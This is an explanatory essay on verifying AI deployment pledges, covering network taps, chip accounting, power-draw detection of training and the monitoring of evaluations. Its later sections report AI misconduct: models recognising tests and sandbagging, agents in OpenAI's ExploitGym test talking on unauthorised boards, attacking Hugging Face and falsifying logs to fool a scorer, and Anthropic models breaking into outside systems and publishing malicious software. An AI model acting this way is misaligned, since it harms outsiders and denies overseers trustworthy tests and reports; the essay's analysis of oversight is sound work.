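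On Cankaya's figures, 100 GPUs out of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rule. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many GPUs for the same number of proofs. Sampling seems to make the amount of computation manageable, but these proofs use whole-number arithmetic and don't reproduce the rounding in ordinary AI chips. Cankaya describes combining the proofs with exact replay as an open problem.

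### Pilots and missing parts

Engineers have started to test these ideas on real hardware. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the monitoring, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. One claim Amodo hopes to make provable is that the chips serving a company's own AI research run a specific model that has passed certain evaluations, which is close to an internal-use pledge. The post gives no detection results from either pilot, and the pilots cover only a few racks, far fewer chips than a fleet of 200,000 GPUs.

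Several parts of Cankaya's system do not exist yet. The taps need a filter that removes signals hidden in the format and timing of network traffic. The most advanced filter Cankaya knows of runs on a reprogrammable switch, but a treaty would probably require one with its logic fixed in hardware. Engineers also have to find a secure way to install and power the taps, and to stop the prover from sending data past them by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya's target is for the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, because Cankaya expects governments and companies to reject a more expensive one. Cankaya's separate cost estimate for the taps assumes that they must handle at most about 100 times the traffic expected from users' requests, an assumption researchers still have to confirm.

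Inference is easier to tap than training. A small group of chips can answer questions without exchanging much data with the rest of the cluster, so a tap on the group's outside link captures the prompts and answers. Training a large model may use an entire cluster, and the verifier would need either a perimeter around all of it or taps on the much faster internal links. Tapping only the clusters that serve staff and customers would still leave a gap, because the chips in a training cluster can also run a finished model, and a developer could use a withheld model there if those chips had no taps.

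## Accounting for chips and telling training from use

Suppose an inspector finds that 20,000 of a developer's chips ran day and night through October. The developer has promised not to use a certain model but has kept the right to train, and it says the chips were training. If the inspector can't test that claim, the developer can make it about every chip it owns, and the inspector could not detect a violation of the promise.

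The verifier therefore has to identify training even when the pledge does not limit it, though it doesn't need to know the size of a training run or what the model learned. It can't classify work it doesn't know about, so it must first establish how many chips exist, where they are and how much they computed.

### Counting the chips

Baker and colleagues compare chips with other things a verifier could track. Electricity and water have many uses besides AI, and datasets and algorithms take up so little space that a developer could keep them almost anywhere. High-end AI chips have few other uses and fill large buildings, so counting them intrudes less on unrelated business.

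New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that governments could track each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building, and could halt production if tracking failed.

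Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, cited in *How to Catch a GPU*, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in a general category for China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace much of this remainder too, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

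Knowing who owns a chip is also different from knowing where it is. The buildings in Epoch's catalogue of large data centres hold only 15% of the chips. Epoch used public sources and concentrated on the biggest sites, so a government that can demand documents should be able to locate a much larger share.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would start with those documents. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies mainly on several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server manufacturers. The threshold for registration is very low. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the treaty would cover every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing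 power. A coalition of states led by the United States and China would monitor those clusters.

### Looking for undeclared data centres

Sales records will have gaps, so the verifier also has to look for undeclared buildings. The most useful clue visible from above is cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers normally found on much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

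This clue disappears as sites shrink. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that one program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to set a precise threshold, so 10 megawatts is a rough guide to what public research can detect, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

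Electricity use similarly makes large sites easier to find than small ones. Large sites need transmission lines that satellites can see, and MIRI's draft treaty suggests inspecting aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of power, to check that nobody has converted them into data centres. Smaller sites are too numerous to investigate one by one. By one estimate, the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about 0.1 megawatts.

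These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if a state is trying to, a verifier can't fully rule out secret sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though sites at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers an underwater site at the upper end of that range and finds it feasible only under demanding conditions, mostly because large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance. It also finds that ordinary industrial buildings would be easier hiding places. That analysis concerns training, and a site for running a finished model could be far smaller.

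People may be a better source than satellites. Baker and colleagues list people who would know about a hidden data centre: builders, maintenance and security staff, chip and power suppliers, finance and legal staff, and the researchers who used it. Any of them could talk to an inspector. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes spies, leaks and interviews among the methods governments could have ready within a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes imagery as one complementary layer of verification.

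The search will also get harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, in five years a 10-megawatt building could do as much computing as a 100-megawatt building does today.

No published method would reliably detect from outside a site with a few hundred chips. This gap is already a serious problem for a ban on use, because a few hundred chips are enough to run a finished model for a research team.

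### Accounting for a cluster's total computation

Once the verifier knows which chips a cluster contains, it can calculate the most they could have computed in a month and subtract the work the prover declared. The rest was either idle time or undeclared work. A meter on the power cable seems an obvious way to tell which, since every operation uses energy and the prover's software can't change the reading.

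Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work such a meter could not rule out. The meter leaves this uncertainty because the energy used per operation varies. On one Nvidia A100 chip, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, mainly because calculations on numbers stored with fewer digits use less energy. Even when the researchers fixed the number format of the declared work, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the numbers the chip was multiplying.

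The verifier has to accept any reading that honest work could have produced, including the most expensive honest work. If the declared work was in fact cheap, the difference is energy that undeclared work could have used. The undeclared work also has to fit into the time that the declared work left free. Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the prover declares, so that h = 0.5 means half. From the researchers' measurements, the undeclared work that a meter can't exclude, as a fraction of that same capacity, is approximately the smaller of

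2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h)

The first expression is the energy limit. It rises with h because more declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy that work needed, and the 0.26 reflects uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The second expression is the time limit. Its factor of 2 allows for undeclared work in a simpler number format that runs twice as fast. If the prover declares 90% of capacity, the time limit is the lower of the two, and undeclared work can be at most 0.2. The worst case is when the prover declares 42%, where both limits equal about 1.16. The meter then can't rule out an amount of undeclared work greater than the chip's total capacity in the declared format.

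This worst case requires every uncertainty to favour the prover at once, which may be impossible in practice. But the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of capacity. The meter is much more useful when the verifier can rerun the declared work to learn how much energy it should have used. With that and the strictest other restrictions in the study, the limit falls to 0.059.

If the same fraction held for a cluster of 10,000 chips, the work of about 590 chips would remain unexplained, which is still enough for secret internal use. Baker and colleagues also doubt that physical sensors can detect small-scale deployment, because it could fall within the sensors' margin of error. They think network taps or security features built into the chips have a better chance.

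Gaps too small to matter alone can also add up, because a violator could combine the unexplained capacity of several known clusters with an undeclared site. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin, for example by making each check able to detect half the computation that would count as a violation.

### Whether a narrower pledge needs less accounting

Verifiers would count chips, search for hidden sites and tally each cluster's computation in the same way whether the pledge forbids training, use or both, because the chips that train a model can also run it. Harack and colleagues treat rules on development and deployment together in this respect. They think states could verify either kind in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, installed purpose-built monitoring hardware and set up a data centre that both sides had checked.

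Adding limits on training to an internal-use pledge makes the accounting only very slightly harder, because the ban on use already requires the verifier to account for small sites and small discrepancies. The accounting would be easier under an agreement that limited only the largest training runs, since the verifier could ignore any site too small for such a run.

The argument doesn't apply to every narrow promise. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier can skip or simplify some tasks when the claim is narrow enough. A developer that only wants to show that a certain service runs a certain model doesn't have to account for its other chips. A promise not to sell a model to the general public also needs little chip accounting, because most of the evidence comes from the market. And if the parties care only about deployment on the scale of ChatGPT, which takes many thousands of chips,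 the verifier can ignore a site with a few hundred. None of these simplifications applies to a promise that the developer's own staff won't use a model.

A deployment-only pledge does save the verifier work once the chips have been counted. To enforce a limit on training, the verifier would have to add up the computation that went into one model, perhaps over several months and several clusters, and might also have to check the training data. Under a deployment-only pledge, it can stop once satisfied that a cluster was training. The developer would keep far more of its secrets if the verifier could recognise training without opening the records. Several experiments in 2026 tried to recognise training from electrical signals.

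### Recognising training from electrical signals

Training and inference draw power differently. Inference runs only a forward pass, while training adds a backward pass that needs about twice as much computation, so training uses roughly three times as much energy for the same amount of text. Training then updates the weights, which depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so the chip's power briefly drops. In a large cluster, the chips also pause together to exchange results, and the whole site's power can rise and fall about once a second.

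Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the sensors built into Nvidia's chips to record nine readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU. Using these readings, a classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. The readings don't expose a model's weights or data. But they pass through software that the operator controls, so a verifier could rely on them only if the hardware prevented the operator from changing them.

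Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a more recent Nvidia chip, so their measurements did not depend on the operator's software. They made 930 five-second recordings at about ten million samples a second. The recordings covered 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each in inference and in three kinds of training, as well as 25 tasks unrelated to AI, such as sorting numbers or leaving the chip idle. The classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Labelling every recording "training" would have scored 55%. Accuracy was still about 95% with only one sample in 256, so a verifier could probably use cheaper equipment.

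The design made the task easier than it would be in practice. Every training recording contained at least one complete weight update, the most noticeable feature of training. The inference recordings contained only forward passes over existing text, as when a model processes a prompt, and no model generated an answer. The workloads did not include reinforcement learning.

A probe on every chip would be expensive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied what a verifier could learn from one power meter for a whole site. They search the readings for the once-a-second rhythm of large training runs and track it as it speeds up or slows down. In five-minute simulated recordings, this method detected at least 96% of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter would have to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more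 than half a second, a modest requirement. The main weakness is that the researchers had no measurements from a real data centre. They took their model of training power from published work and built the model of inference themselves.

In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson recorded the current of one H200 while it did only what its operator had declared (reading prompts, generating text or standing idle), then fitted a detector that raises an alarm at anything else. The full set of recordings, which also included training and other tests, lasted 23.4 hours and used one very small language model with 168 million parameters. On the test day, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm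 in 8.8 hours, but less than half an hour of that was text generation and the rest was idle, so the data are consistent with as many as six false alarms an hour on a busy server.

This detector depends heavily on the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the detector flagged all of it as undeclared. If the recordings include some training, the detector can miss later training without any sign of a fault. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and test the detector from time to time with work that should set it off.

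Deliberate disguise reduced detection in most of these studies, to below half in the hardest cases. Detectors did much better when they were trained on similar disguises or monitored activity for longer. Disguise also usually made training slower or less efficient.

All four studies looked for forbidden training in a place where inference was allowed. Under a deployment-only pledge, training is allowed and inference is the violation. Kimpson and colleagues note that the site-wide meter would also react to any training that an agreement permits. Under a deployment-only pledge, that means all training. A reading that confirms a large training run doesn't rule out a few hundred chips in the same building being used to answer staff questions.

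Kimpson's method could in principle be reversed, so that the verifier records declared training and anything else sets off an alarm. Nobody has published such a test. It would also suit this kind of pledge badly, because a developer that is free to train as it likes will keep changing its training methods, and each change could set off the alarm until the verifier makes new recordings.

These signals could still expose some false answers. If a developer says that a cluster spent all of October on pre-training, the verifier should see weight updates every few seconds for most of the month. Several days without updates would contradict the claim, and the verifier could detect this without reading any files.

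### Why most alarms would be false

Even at 97% accuracy, false alarms can outnumber correct alarms, as in the earlier example of monthly inspections. Suppose a developer declares 1,000 chips as serving customers, but ten of them are secretly training, and a detector recognises 97% of training chips and correctly clears 97% of the others. These two rates are a reasonable illustration, though an overall accuracy of 97% does not guarantee either of them.

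The detector would flag 9.7 of the ten training chips on average. It would also flag 3% of the 990 honest ones, or 29.7. Of about 39 alarms, fewer than ten would be true:

9.7 / (9.7 + 29.7) ≈ 25%

The rates Rahman and Tajdari measured, 98.9% and 96.94%, also give about a quarter. The result would be the same if the developer had declared 1,000 chips as training and ten were secretly running inference for its staff, provided the detector recognised inference equally well.

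The verifier could reduce false alarms by acting only when two separate recordings of a chip both raise an alarm. If the errors were independent, it would catch about 9.4 of the ten chips and wrongly flag about 0.9 of the others, so roughly 91% of its alarms would be true. But a legitimate job that looks like training at noon will probably still look like training at one o'clock, and repeating the measurement won't correct the error.

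Large violations are easier to detect, because thousands of chips training one model show the same pattern at the same time. Kimpson and colleagues describe a test that combines the results of many five-minute recordings, and in their simulations it kept false alarms to about one in a thousand over a full day. Secret use of a finished model doesn't produce this pattern, because a few chips can run the model and separate groups of chips don't need to synchronize.

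Kimpson compares a single alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which requires inspectors to investigate but does not prove that anyone broke the rules. The alarm may have come from a fault, or the developer may have had a good reason to change its plans.

### Reinforcement learning and evaluation

Reinforcement learning would remain a problem even with a better sensor, because much of the work is inference. Suppose one step of a training run takes 15 minutes and the model spends ten of those minutes attempting tasks. Of the 180 five-second recordings in that step, 120 would contain no weight update. A perfect classifier would classify those 120, two thirds of the total, as inference, and the developer would still be right to say that the whole step was training.

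The case is even harder when engineers use separate machines for the attempts and the updates. The machines that generate the attempts periodically receive new weights but never compute an update, so their power draw could look like that of a customer-facing service all month. If the verifier treated them as deployed, it would accuse an honest developer, but if it accepted them as part of a training run, a dishonest developer could connect its engineers to the same machines.

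The verifier could compare the amount of inference with the number of updates. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, the model produced 2,048 answers before each update, so a cluster that made 100 updates in a day should have needed about 204,800 answers. If the machines had done enough inference for 300,000 answers of the same length, the developer would have to explain the other roughly 95,000. It might reply that the answers were longer than usual or that it had thrown some away, and the verifier would need the records to check. This comparison can't detect a small amount of secret use, because answer lengths vary too much.

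Even a clear sign of weight updates does not prove that a model was trained. Some of Kimpson's test runs computed every update and then discarded it, so the model learned nothing, yet the detector flagged those runs just as it flagged real training. A classifier can recognise training computations from the current in a cable, but the current does not show whether the updates were kept.

Evaluation involves no weight updates, so on a single chip it looks like ordinary service. Across a whole site, it could instead be mistaken for training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that bulk evaluation may repeat the same operations across many chips in step, producing a rhythm like that of training. An instrument monitoring one chip and another monitoring the site could therefore classify the same tests differently, even if neither had been tampered with, and neither would identify them as evaluation.

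Suppose a model is asked to fix a software bug. The request could be a test question, a practice task in reinforcement learning, or part of an engineer's work. If the model, wording and settings are the same, the chip performs the same operations and draws the same current. The three uses differ in what happens to the answer afterwards, so a more sensitive probe or a better classifier could not tell them apart.

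To establish why an answer was generated, the verifier has to follow it through the developer's records. For reinforcement learning, the verifier could find a sampled answer in the batch that the developer says it used for the next update, and rerun that update to confirm that it produces the new weights. It would also have to check that the answer did not reach an engineer. The records of an evaluation are shorter and easier to fake, because they end in a table of scores and a developer can produce scores for almost any set of answers.

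## Whether evaluations can be left out

A verifier may have to open some test records to confirm that a cluster was running tests and not doing an engineer's work, but the developer could still test whatever it liked. There are two arguments for a pledge that also covers evaluation. One is that nobody can apply a pledge about dangerous models without finding out which models are dangerous. The other is that tests have harmed outsiders.

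### Pledges that depend on what a model can do

Suppose a developer promises not to deploy any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Nobody can tell from a model's weights whether the promise covers it, so somebody has to test the model. The developer's own tests are poor evidence, because a low score lets the developer sell the model. The verifier therefore has to run the tests, or at least watch them.

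This argument assumes that pledges depend on capability, as proposed rules often do. Baker and colleagues give the example of halting large-scale deployment of a model while it would pose unmanageable security risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let a government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Most of the voluntary pledges of 2026 don't depend on capability. OpenAI, for example, withheld one named model, and an inspector could apply that decision without knowing what the model can do.

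The argument also depends on the premise that only testing reveals capability, which is nearly true. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) observes that facts about a model's training are a poor basis for precise claims about its abilities. As a partial alternative, Harack and colleagues suggest using the developer's algorithm to train small models on known data, measuring how ability grows with size, and extrapolating. Such a forecast could expose a suspiciously low score, but it would be a rough guide to any specific ability. The method also requires access to the training algorithm, which developers guard closely.

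Most of the evidence for distrusting a developer's own tests concerns scores that are too high. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a laboratory that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best. It also cites a study that found strong signs that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. Under a pledge, the developer would instead have an incentive to score low, and if it knew the questions, it could train the model to fail them. How often developers would do this is unknown, but a verifier can't design its checks assuming they never would.

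### Triggers that need no test

The parties can leave out evaluations by choosing a trigger for the pledge that doesn't mention capability. They can name a specific model, for example, although the developer can then escape the pledge by changing the model slightly.

The parties could deal with that problem by setting a cutoff date. They could put every model finished before January 1 on an approved list and add nothing afterwards, so nobody would have to test anything. But this would also forbid harmless updates and safety repairs, so few developers would accept it for long. It also wouldn't quite freeze capability, since an old model can do more when its developer gives it better tools.

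A compute threshold exempts small models and covers large ones. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Anthropic's proposal sets it at 10^25 and applies only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The tenfold difference suggests how uncertain the link between computation and danger is. Baker and colleagues warn that a limit on operations may not serve a goal such as preventing harmful capabilities.

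Training methods also improve over time, so the same amount of computation produces more capable models. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 4 × 10^26 operations today, and that the requirement halves every year. After two years, a threshold of 10^26 would no longer cover such models. Harack and colleagues point to distillation as a further difficulty. A developer can use a strong model to write training data for another model, which may then become far more capable than others trained with the same amount of computation. This is hard to detect because the training can look ordinary.

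They also suggest capping the size of models below that of the smallest model that could plausibly pose a serious threat. A verifier could determine a model's size from its weights without testing the model. But a developer could connect several permitted models into one much more capable system.

Baker and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds that governments reassess periodically. Setting these thresholds well and reassessing them requires evaluations, but researchers could do these on public models or on models whose developers volunteer them. The verifier can then enforce a compute threshold without testing the pledged model, but it has to add up the computation that went into that model, which requires access to the developer's training records.

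Anthropic's proposal combines the two kinds of trigger. Computation and company size determine which developers must test their models and engage an independent evaluator, and the government can then block a model that proves too dangerous. A pledge could similarly forbid deploying any model above a low threshold until it passes tests. Developers would have to submit only the models they wanted to deploy, so the verifier would not need access to any others. This is better than either trigger alone, but it relies on tests to show that a model is safe enough to deploy, and tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe.

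### How much a low score proves

Harack and colleagues treat a test result as a lower bound on ability. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or a little more training, and users often keep discovering a model's abilities for months after its release. A low score is therefore a weaker reason to lift a pledge than a high score is to apply one.

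A low score is even weaker evidence if the model can recognise that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a collection of 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five yes-or-no questions about each. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. Within each of the three families of closed models, the newest did best. The strongest model overall was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced, so current models may do better.

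This experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. It did not establish how often they consider the question unprompted, or whether they then behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for signs of recognition in the internal activity of six open models. In every model, this activity separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7 on the same scale, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no hint that it suspected a test. Some of the internal difference may reflect style, since benchmark questions are written differently from ordinary chat. Even so, an inspector who only searches a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested will probably miss much of this recognition.

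A verifier can't simply correct the scores for evaluation awareness either. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring it in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. A model that readily identifies tests may not change its behaviour when a prompt mentions safety.

Doubts of this kind have already affected assessments of leading models. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of one model because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested. GPT-6 Astra's perfect result on OpenAI's test for exceeding authorised scope should be treated with the same caution. Transformer reports that Astra expressed much more awareness of being tested than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that Apollo Research doubted the value of its own tests as a result. A correction to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra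 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Astra may well be better behaved than its predecessor, but its perfect result can't show by how much.

Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is a more direct threat to a capability trigger. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do worse on evaluations without being caught. This doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted, but a developer that wants to break a pledge can tell its model to underperform, or hide an ability behind a password that only the developer knows. Harack and colleagues say it is unclear whether even skilled inspectors with full access would find such a password. Retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities might fail, because a well-locked model may show no trace of them.

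The value of tests therefore depends on whether the model's developer wants an accurate result. A company that wants to know whether its model is dangerous can give testers the weights, the training history and time to try many methods, which makes a low score meaningful. But a government that wants a rival to believe its model is harmless can prepare the model to pass the tests. A pledge that lifts its ban whenever a model scores below a threshold would then be easy to evade, and keeping the ban on every large new model would be safer.

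### Tests that harmed outsiders

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many agents had tasks that could not be completed as instructed. ExploitGym's designers estimate that this fault affects 30% to 40% of its targets.

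About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to put into production. If OpenAI had promised in June not to release that model or use it for internal work, the attack would not have broken the promise by METR's account, because the agents were taking a test. An inspector could have checked the pledge perfectly and still reported compliance while the agents were inside another company's systems. It is less clear whether OpenAI also used the model for other things, because the company removed some details of the model's training and use from METR's report.

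The remaining 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that restrict hacking in the public version. METR did not assess those filters but thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. A pledge that limits use but not testing can therefore leave the more dangerous version of a model unregulated.

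Anthropic found four cases of its own, all in cybersecurity tests it regularly runs before release. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In each of the seven test runs, a single agent worked for 10 to 34 hours.

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.
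- An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped once it realised they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode, the model usually carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It kept asserting that its surroundings were simulated despite strong evidence that they weren't.

None of these runs would have broken a deployment-only pledge either. The early version of Opus 4.6 and the research model are the clearest cases, since neither was a product. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 show that a model intended for sale can also do harm before anyone buys it. All four tests came from one outside partner, Irregular, so a rule that applied only to a developer's own laboratories might have missed them.

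Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The company later simulated the Mythos 5 case, and that model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The test therefore doesn't show how those two models would behave on the real internet.

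These incidents are strong evidence that a deployment-only pledge doesn't prevent all the harm a model can do. They don't show that such a pledge can't be checked, since the inspector in the OpenAI example would have correctly reported that nobody had deployed the model. The harm argument therefore concerns what a pledge should forbid, and it affects verification only if the parties define deployment by contact with outside systems or accept some European officials' view that the research exemption ends when a model escapes.

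### A separate rule on test environments

One objection is that these were containment failures. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. A government could require this isolation for every test of hacking ability, whether or not the developer had made a pledge about deployment. Inspectors would need to examine only the networks, not the models, test questions or scores.

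This works for most of the cases, but not all. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, and according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had internet access by design. A ban on connected tests would prevent a repeat, but testers could not then learn how a model behaves on the internet its customers will use. A rule could instead allow connected tests with advance notice and software that blocks dangerous actions as they happen. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents.

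The OpenAI case also shows why a developer's assurance that a test is isolated is not enough. OpenAI's engineers wrongly thought they had separated the agents from one another. Someone independent would have to try to defeat the separation before the test began. A rule on test environments would also have to cover training. METR notes that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

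A containment rule is still a rule about evaluation, so anyone who raises the objection accepts a small part of what they dispute. The developer must let inspectors check the barriers around a test, but can keep the test's contents and results secret. This is much less intrusive than a full-scope pledge, and governments could adopt the rule separately, with its own inspectors. The harm argument supports this kind of rule, but not giving outsiders access to every evaluation a developer runs.

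### Ways to monitor evaluations

A verifier may want to measure a model's abilities, prevent accidents or confirm that declared tests really were tests. For each of these goals, it can choose among several methods, which differ in what they reveal.

| Method | What the verifier learns | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | How the model performs on the tester's own tasks | Abilities the tests fail to bring out |
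| Observers | How the developer sets up and interprets its tests | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Logs | What the model received and what it did | Missing or falsified entries |
| Isolation checks | Whether anything can leave the test environment | What the model can do |
| Private tests on private models | An agreed result, such as pass or fail | Whether the model held back |

An independent tester can easily send questions through an ordinary account, but the developer sees every one. Contracts and promises not to keep records reduce the risk that the questions end up in training data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly. The tester could keep its questions secret by running the model on its own machines, but Trask and colleagues know of no leading developer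 that has handed over its weights for this purpose. Anthropic's policy proposal asks an independent evaluator to review the developer's tests and risk reports. Such a review exposes fewer of the developer's secrets but could miss a danger that the developer never tested for.

Observers can ask why a test was set up as it was, though the developer's terms may limit them severely. OpenAI restricted METR's investigators to seven questions about a period of less than three weeks. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. The investigators also couldn't query the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a sensible precaution, but the more completely a developer stops using a model, the less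 an outsider can learn about it by testing.

Anthropic has offered METR better terms for investigating its own incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers records from outside the incident period, and allows employees to share confidential information. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. It would include tracing the misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs, so an investigation that starts with a test may also require training records.

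Of these methods, only logs let a verifier reconstruct a test after it has ended. METR worked from about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of these records, apparently to deceive an automatic scorer. METR found only small, obvious trials of the technique but could not rule out subtler ones. An inspector should therefore prefer records made by equipment that the model under test cannot reach.

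Complete logs are also hard to search. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents, but it missed a set of runs that contained the fourth. The company then searched about 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review more closely, and the company found no further case as serious. Automated review can also be mistaken. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Developers also have a reason to resist sharing logs, since a model's raw reasoning may reveal how they trained it. OpenAI let METR publish only 30 verbatim excerpts.

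An isolation check reveals the least about the model and may be the most useful method for a deployment-only pledge. An inspector traces the connections around the test machines and tries to get data out. If only a table of scores can leave, the model can't attack anyone outside, and the developer's engineers can't use its answers in their work. The check would then address both accidental harm and secret internal use without anyone having to read the test questions. Safety researchers learn a great deal from reading a model's answers, especially the strange ones, but they would have to read them inside the sealed area, under rules about what they could take out.

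### Private tests on private models

Trask and colleagues used confidential computing to hide a tester's questions from the developer and the developer's model from the tester. Their test ran in a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. The processor contains a secret key installed at the factory, which it uses to sign a short code computed from the software it is running. Both sides check that this code matches the software they agreed on. They then send in the encrypted weights and questions, the enclave runs the test, and only the agreed result comes out.

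The earlier demonstration by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic used only GPT-2, a small public model, and five questions. The new one tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on questions about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that had not been exposed to any model before. A second test with Singapore's AI safety institute used private questions about harmful content in that country. Trask and colleagues reported a computing overhead of under 5% and found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than the hardware.

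The pilot is less persuasive as a model for checking a reluctant developer. Google supplied the model, the cloud computers and the service that confirmed the enclave's signature, whereas rival states would want hardware and signatures that neither of them controls. Some of the software was proprietary, and the testers knowingly accepted that they could not inspect all of it. The test also ran on a single Nvidia H100, but the largest models need many chips working together.

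To check a pledge, the verifier would also need proof that the model in the enclave is the one the developer promised not to deploy. It could compare the weights with a commitment deposited earlier. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes building this kind of proof into the hardware, which could also show that certain tests ran at regular intervals during training.

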